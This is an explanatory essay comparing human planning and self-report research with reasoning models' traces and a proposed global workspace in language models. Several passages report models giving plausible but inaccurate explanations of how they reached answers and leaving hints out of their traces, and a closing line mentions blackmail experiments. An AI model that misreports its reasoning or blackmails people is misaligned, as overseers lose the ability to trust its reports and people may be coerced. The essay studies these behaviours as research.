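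Thirty people played over five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features of the board. Their ratings rose by an average of 90 points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Slightly worse judgement of positions lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Planning depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

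The fitted depths were four to six moves, more than players reported or earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the program plans the later moves only loosely. It also often keeps searching when the result would not change its choice, whereas people stop at more sensible points. When the researchers added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depths were lower but still increased with expertise.

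How far ahead people plan depends on the situation as well as the player. When people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned further ahead with more time but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more at the 20-second limit. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that in puzzles requiring one to eight steps of lookahead, people's initial plans usually matched the minimum depth needed. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes people as using quick, shallow simulation in an unfamiliar game, rather than the roughly five-move search that fits experienced players.

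### Planning a sentence while saying it

Speaking is closer to a language model's task than playing a board game is, because a speaker also produces words in order. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, asked people to add two numbers and say the sum. Some gave only the sum, some began a sentence with it, and others ended a sentence with it, as in "The answer is fifty-eight".

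In the first experiment, people waited just as long before speaking whether the sum came first or last in the sentence, and they waited longer for harder sums. Once they started, the difficulty of the sum did not affect how long the sentence took. A speaker who plans one word at a time could begin "The answer is" immediately and do the addition while saying it, but there was no measurable sign that people did this.

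In a second experiment, people had to start speaking before a timer ran out. For comparable sums, the average wait before speaking fell from 2,281 to 634 milliseconds, and 96% of the answers were still correct. People now did part of the calculation while talking. They took 771 milliseconds to say "The answer is" when the final digit was hard to calculate, compared with 729 when it was easy. But a hard final digit also delayed the first word by 26 milliseconds on average, so even under time pressure people had worked on that digit before they started speaking. Unlike the first experiment, this one also kept the numbers on the screen while people spoke, which made it easier to calculate and talk at once.

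Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can choose how much to plan before they begin. Language models also sometimes prepare for a later word. For example, a representation of "accountant" can lead a model to write "an" before it. Experiments with dots show that models can also use the forward passes for intervening words to do further calculation. Maar and colleagues argue that this kind of planning is plausible in models because people plan what they are about to say, even though they are often poor at planning in general.

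A speaker can think silently for two seconds before answering, but a model can run more passes on a problem only by writing something. A model told to answer immediately is therefore under a stricter limit than anyone in the timed experiment. When a model can reason in writing, the writing does some of the work a person can do during a pause.

### Explaining a choice afterwards

When people say why they did something, they may be inferring the reason. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists knew what had influenced people because the psychologists had set up the influence, much as AI researchers plant hints.

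In one experiment, participants received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then had to repeat it. Some were given a good reason for the repetition (the research was important) and others a poor one (the experimenter was curious). Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time and reacted less strongly to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks did not hurt much. Yet they did not report significantly less pain.

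In another study, people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree more with what they had written. When researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A control group remembered their old opinions accurately, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the mistake.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behavior by judging what would plausibly cause it, using general beliefs about why people act as they do. The explanation will be right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this account, even a correct explanation does not come from observing one's own thinking.

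Their case has weaknesses. They suspected that in many of the studies, what people said was unrelated to what they did, but only three of the researchers they wrote to could supply the figures needed to check. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that the results could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they had secretly swapped it for the other one. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

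Models behave similarly when questioned afterwards. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by an unusual method, it described the method taught in schools. Models that left Einstein off a list because of an inserted sentence usually gave a more respectable reason. Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts explanations like these, and the human text that models learn from contains many plausible reasons for human behaviour. However, the similar outcomes do not show that people and models produce their explanations by the same process.

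### Thinking aloud

Three years later, *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) defended a different kind of report, in which people say whatever is on their mind during a task. They put into words what they are already attending to, so they don't have to remember it or work out a reason for it. Ericsson and Simon argue that the errors Nisbett and Wilson reviewed arose because researchers asked about things that participants had never attended to, so the participants had to guess.

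Verbal reports differ in how much has to happen before a person can speak. Repeating a number held in memory takes almost no extra work. Describing a mental image requires putting it into words, but the thinking can otherwise continue as before. Answering a question about motives may require a new inference, which makes the answer weaker evidence about the original process. Delay makes reports worse because people forget individual attempts. Practised steps also become automatic and leave little to report.

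Ericsson and Simon do not assume that any of these reports are accurate. If someone merely agrees that they used subgoals, the evidence is weak, because they could say so without having used any. The evidence is stronger if they immediately name particular subgoals that suit the problem and fit other evidence about how they solved it, because that answer is much harder to explain unless they remember using them.

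*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared thinking aloud while making a decision with reporting on it afterward. Thinking aloud generally worked better. It produced more statements and more information about the steps leading to a decision, although a fuller report is not necessarily more accurate.

A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in its timing, because the model writes it before the answer and without being asked to explain its reasons. In Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud normally reveals thinking that would have happened anyway, but writing a trace can be part of how a model solves the problem. Without a trace, Qwen3-32B did no better than chance on the digit-counting task. In this respect, a trace is more like the figures someone writes on paper during a long multiplication. These figures are good evidence of the intermediate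 results, since the person uses them, but they don't necessarily show why the person chose that method.

The summaries that most commercial models show to users are different again, and closer to an observer's notes on someone else thinking aloud.

Ericsson and Simon's argument also depends on a link between attention and speech that may not exist in language models. If a hint changes the answer without appearing in the trace, the model may have been able to report the hint but left it out, or the hint may have acted through processes the model cannot put into words. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which of its representations a model can report.

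### The global workspace

The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, addresses this question with an approach taken from a theory of the human brain. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that run in parallel without awareness. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech, memory and deliberate reasoning.

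*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the representations the lens picks out are ready for speech and also serve the other purposes the theory assigns to a workspace. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7. In another, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The workspace representation therefore affected deliberate answers but did not control routine prediction.

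The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain-based version of the theory, assess the likeness in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They consider the discovery a landmark. They have a stake in the theory, and Anthropic invited the commentary, but they proposed further tests that could have counted against the comparison.

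One of these tests, on self-control, had the model read a passage that suggested France without naming it, then name a different country. When the researchers removed the representation of France from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it named France when it was supposed to avoid it about five times as often. The model seems to need the representation to hold back an obvious response. In people and other primates, holding back such a response depends partly on the prefrontal cortex.

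Dehaene and Naccache also point out several differences:

- In people, information enters the workspace suddenly or not at all. Later analyses found a similar switch in the model, which represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous in its early layers and settled on one interpretation further up, but it is unclear how closely this matches the brain.
- People can hold three or four items in working memory. The model's workspace holds about 25 words at a time, although many of them overlap, and they seem to amount to around six separate ideas. Holding a concept in mind made the model only moderately worse at arithmetic.
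- The brain keeps information active through loops between regions. A standard transformer has no such loops within a pass, though writing tokens and reading them back partly makes up for this.
- A conversation does not change the model's weights, so it forms no lasting memory of what happened.

In a separate commentary, researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, describe the findings as highly significant but remain uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace. The Anthropic researchers claim that the model resembles the brain more in function than in structure, since a transformer has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate specialised processors. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

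Dehaene and Naccache think people can observe their own thinking, but mainly when it is slow and goes one step at a time. They suspect the same is true of the model, and mention its mistaken account of how it adds, though they say the evidence is still thin. If they are right, a trace should be most accurate about the long chains of steps that a model has to write down anyway, and least accurate about quick influences such as a suggested answer.

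### Point by point

| | People | Reasoning models | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Four to six moves in a practised game, fewer in a new one | A word or phrase, and in some models a line of verse | Measured in both, but in different units |
| Subgoals | Set when something blocks the way to the goal | Often written in the trace, and some change the later steps | Effects measured in models; the likeness to means-ends analysis is verbal |
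| Revision | Search tends to stop when it is unlikely to change the choice | Writing often continues after the answer has settled | Measured in both, and they differ |
| Working memory | Three or four items | About six ideas in the activations, plus everything in the text | Measured in both, by different methods |
| Persistence of the goal | Can survive interruptions and last for years | Depends largely on text that the model can still read | Mostly verbal |
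| Accuracy of report | Usually better during a task than afterwards | Better in the trace than in later explanations, in the few direct tests | Measured in both, with similar results |

Human and model planning horizons are hard to compare because a move in a game may involve a lot of thought, while a token may be half a word. The methods also differ, since Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred depth from people's choices, whereas researchers estimate a model's horizon largely from its activations. A better-supported similarity is that people and models both plan further ahead on some tasks than on others.

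Subgoals in a trace can meet Ericsson and Simon's standard. When a model writes that it will first convert a number to decimal, it states a specific subgoal that suits the problem, and resampling shows that the conversion usually follows. A general remark such as "let me break this down" is much weaker evidence. Even a useful subgoal may not come from means-ends analysis, in which the solver compares the current situation with the goal. The model may instead have learned that solutions to such problems often begin with that step.

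When models revise their reasoning, their wording resembles people's more closely than their behaviour does. Models learned "wait" from people, and they do use it less when their activations favour one answer throughout. But further thought takes people time and effort, so they have a reason to stop. DeepSeek's first reasoning model earned the same reward for a correct answer however long its trace was, so training did not directly encourage it to stop once it had settled on an answer.

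To keep pursuing a goal, a person has to hold it in memory or recall it after an interruption, whereas a model can look back at the prompt and its own written plan, however long ago they appeared. Holding information in the activations still seems to matter. Dehaene and Naccache describe preliminary tests in which the last word of a sequence depended on the first. Removing the workspace representations made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

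Because a model depends on the text, someone can change its stated plan undetected, much as Johansson and colleagues swapped the photographs. People mostly accepted the swapped face as their own choice and defended it. Models often respond to an inserted sentence as if they had generated it, but in the blackmail experiments such sentences rarely changed the model's final action.
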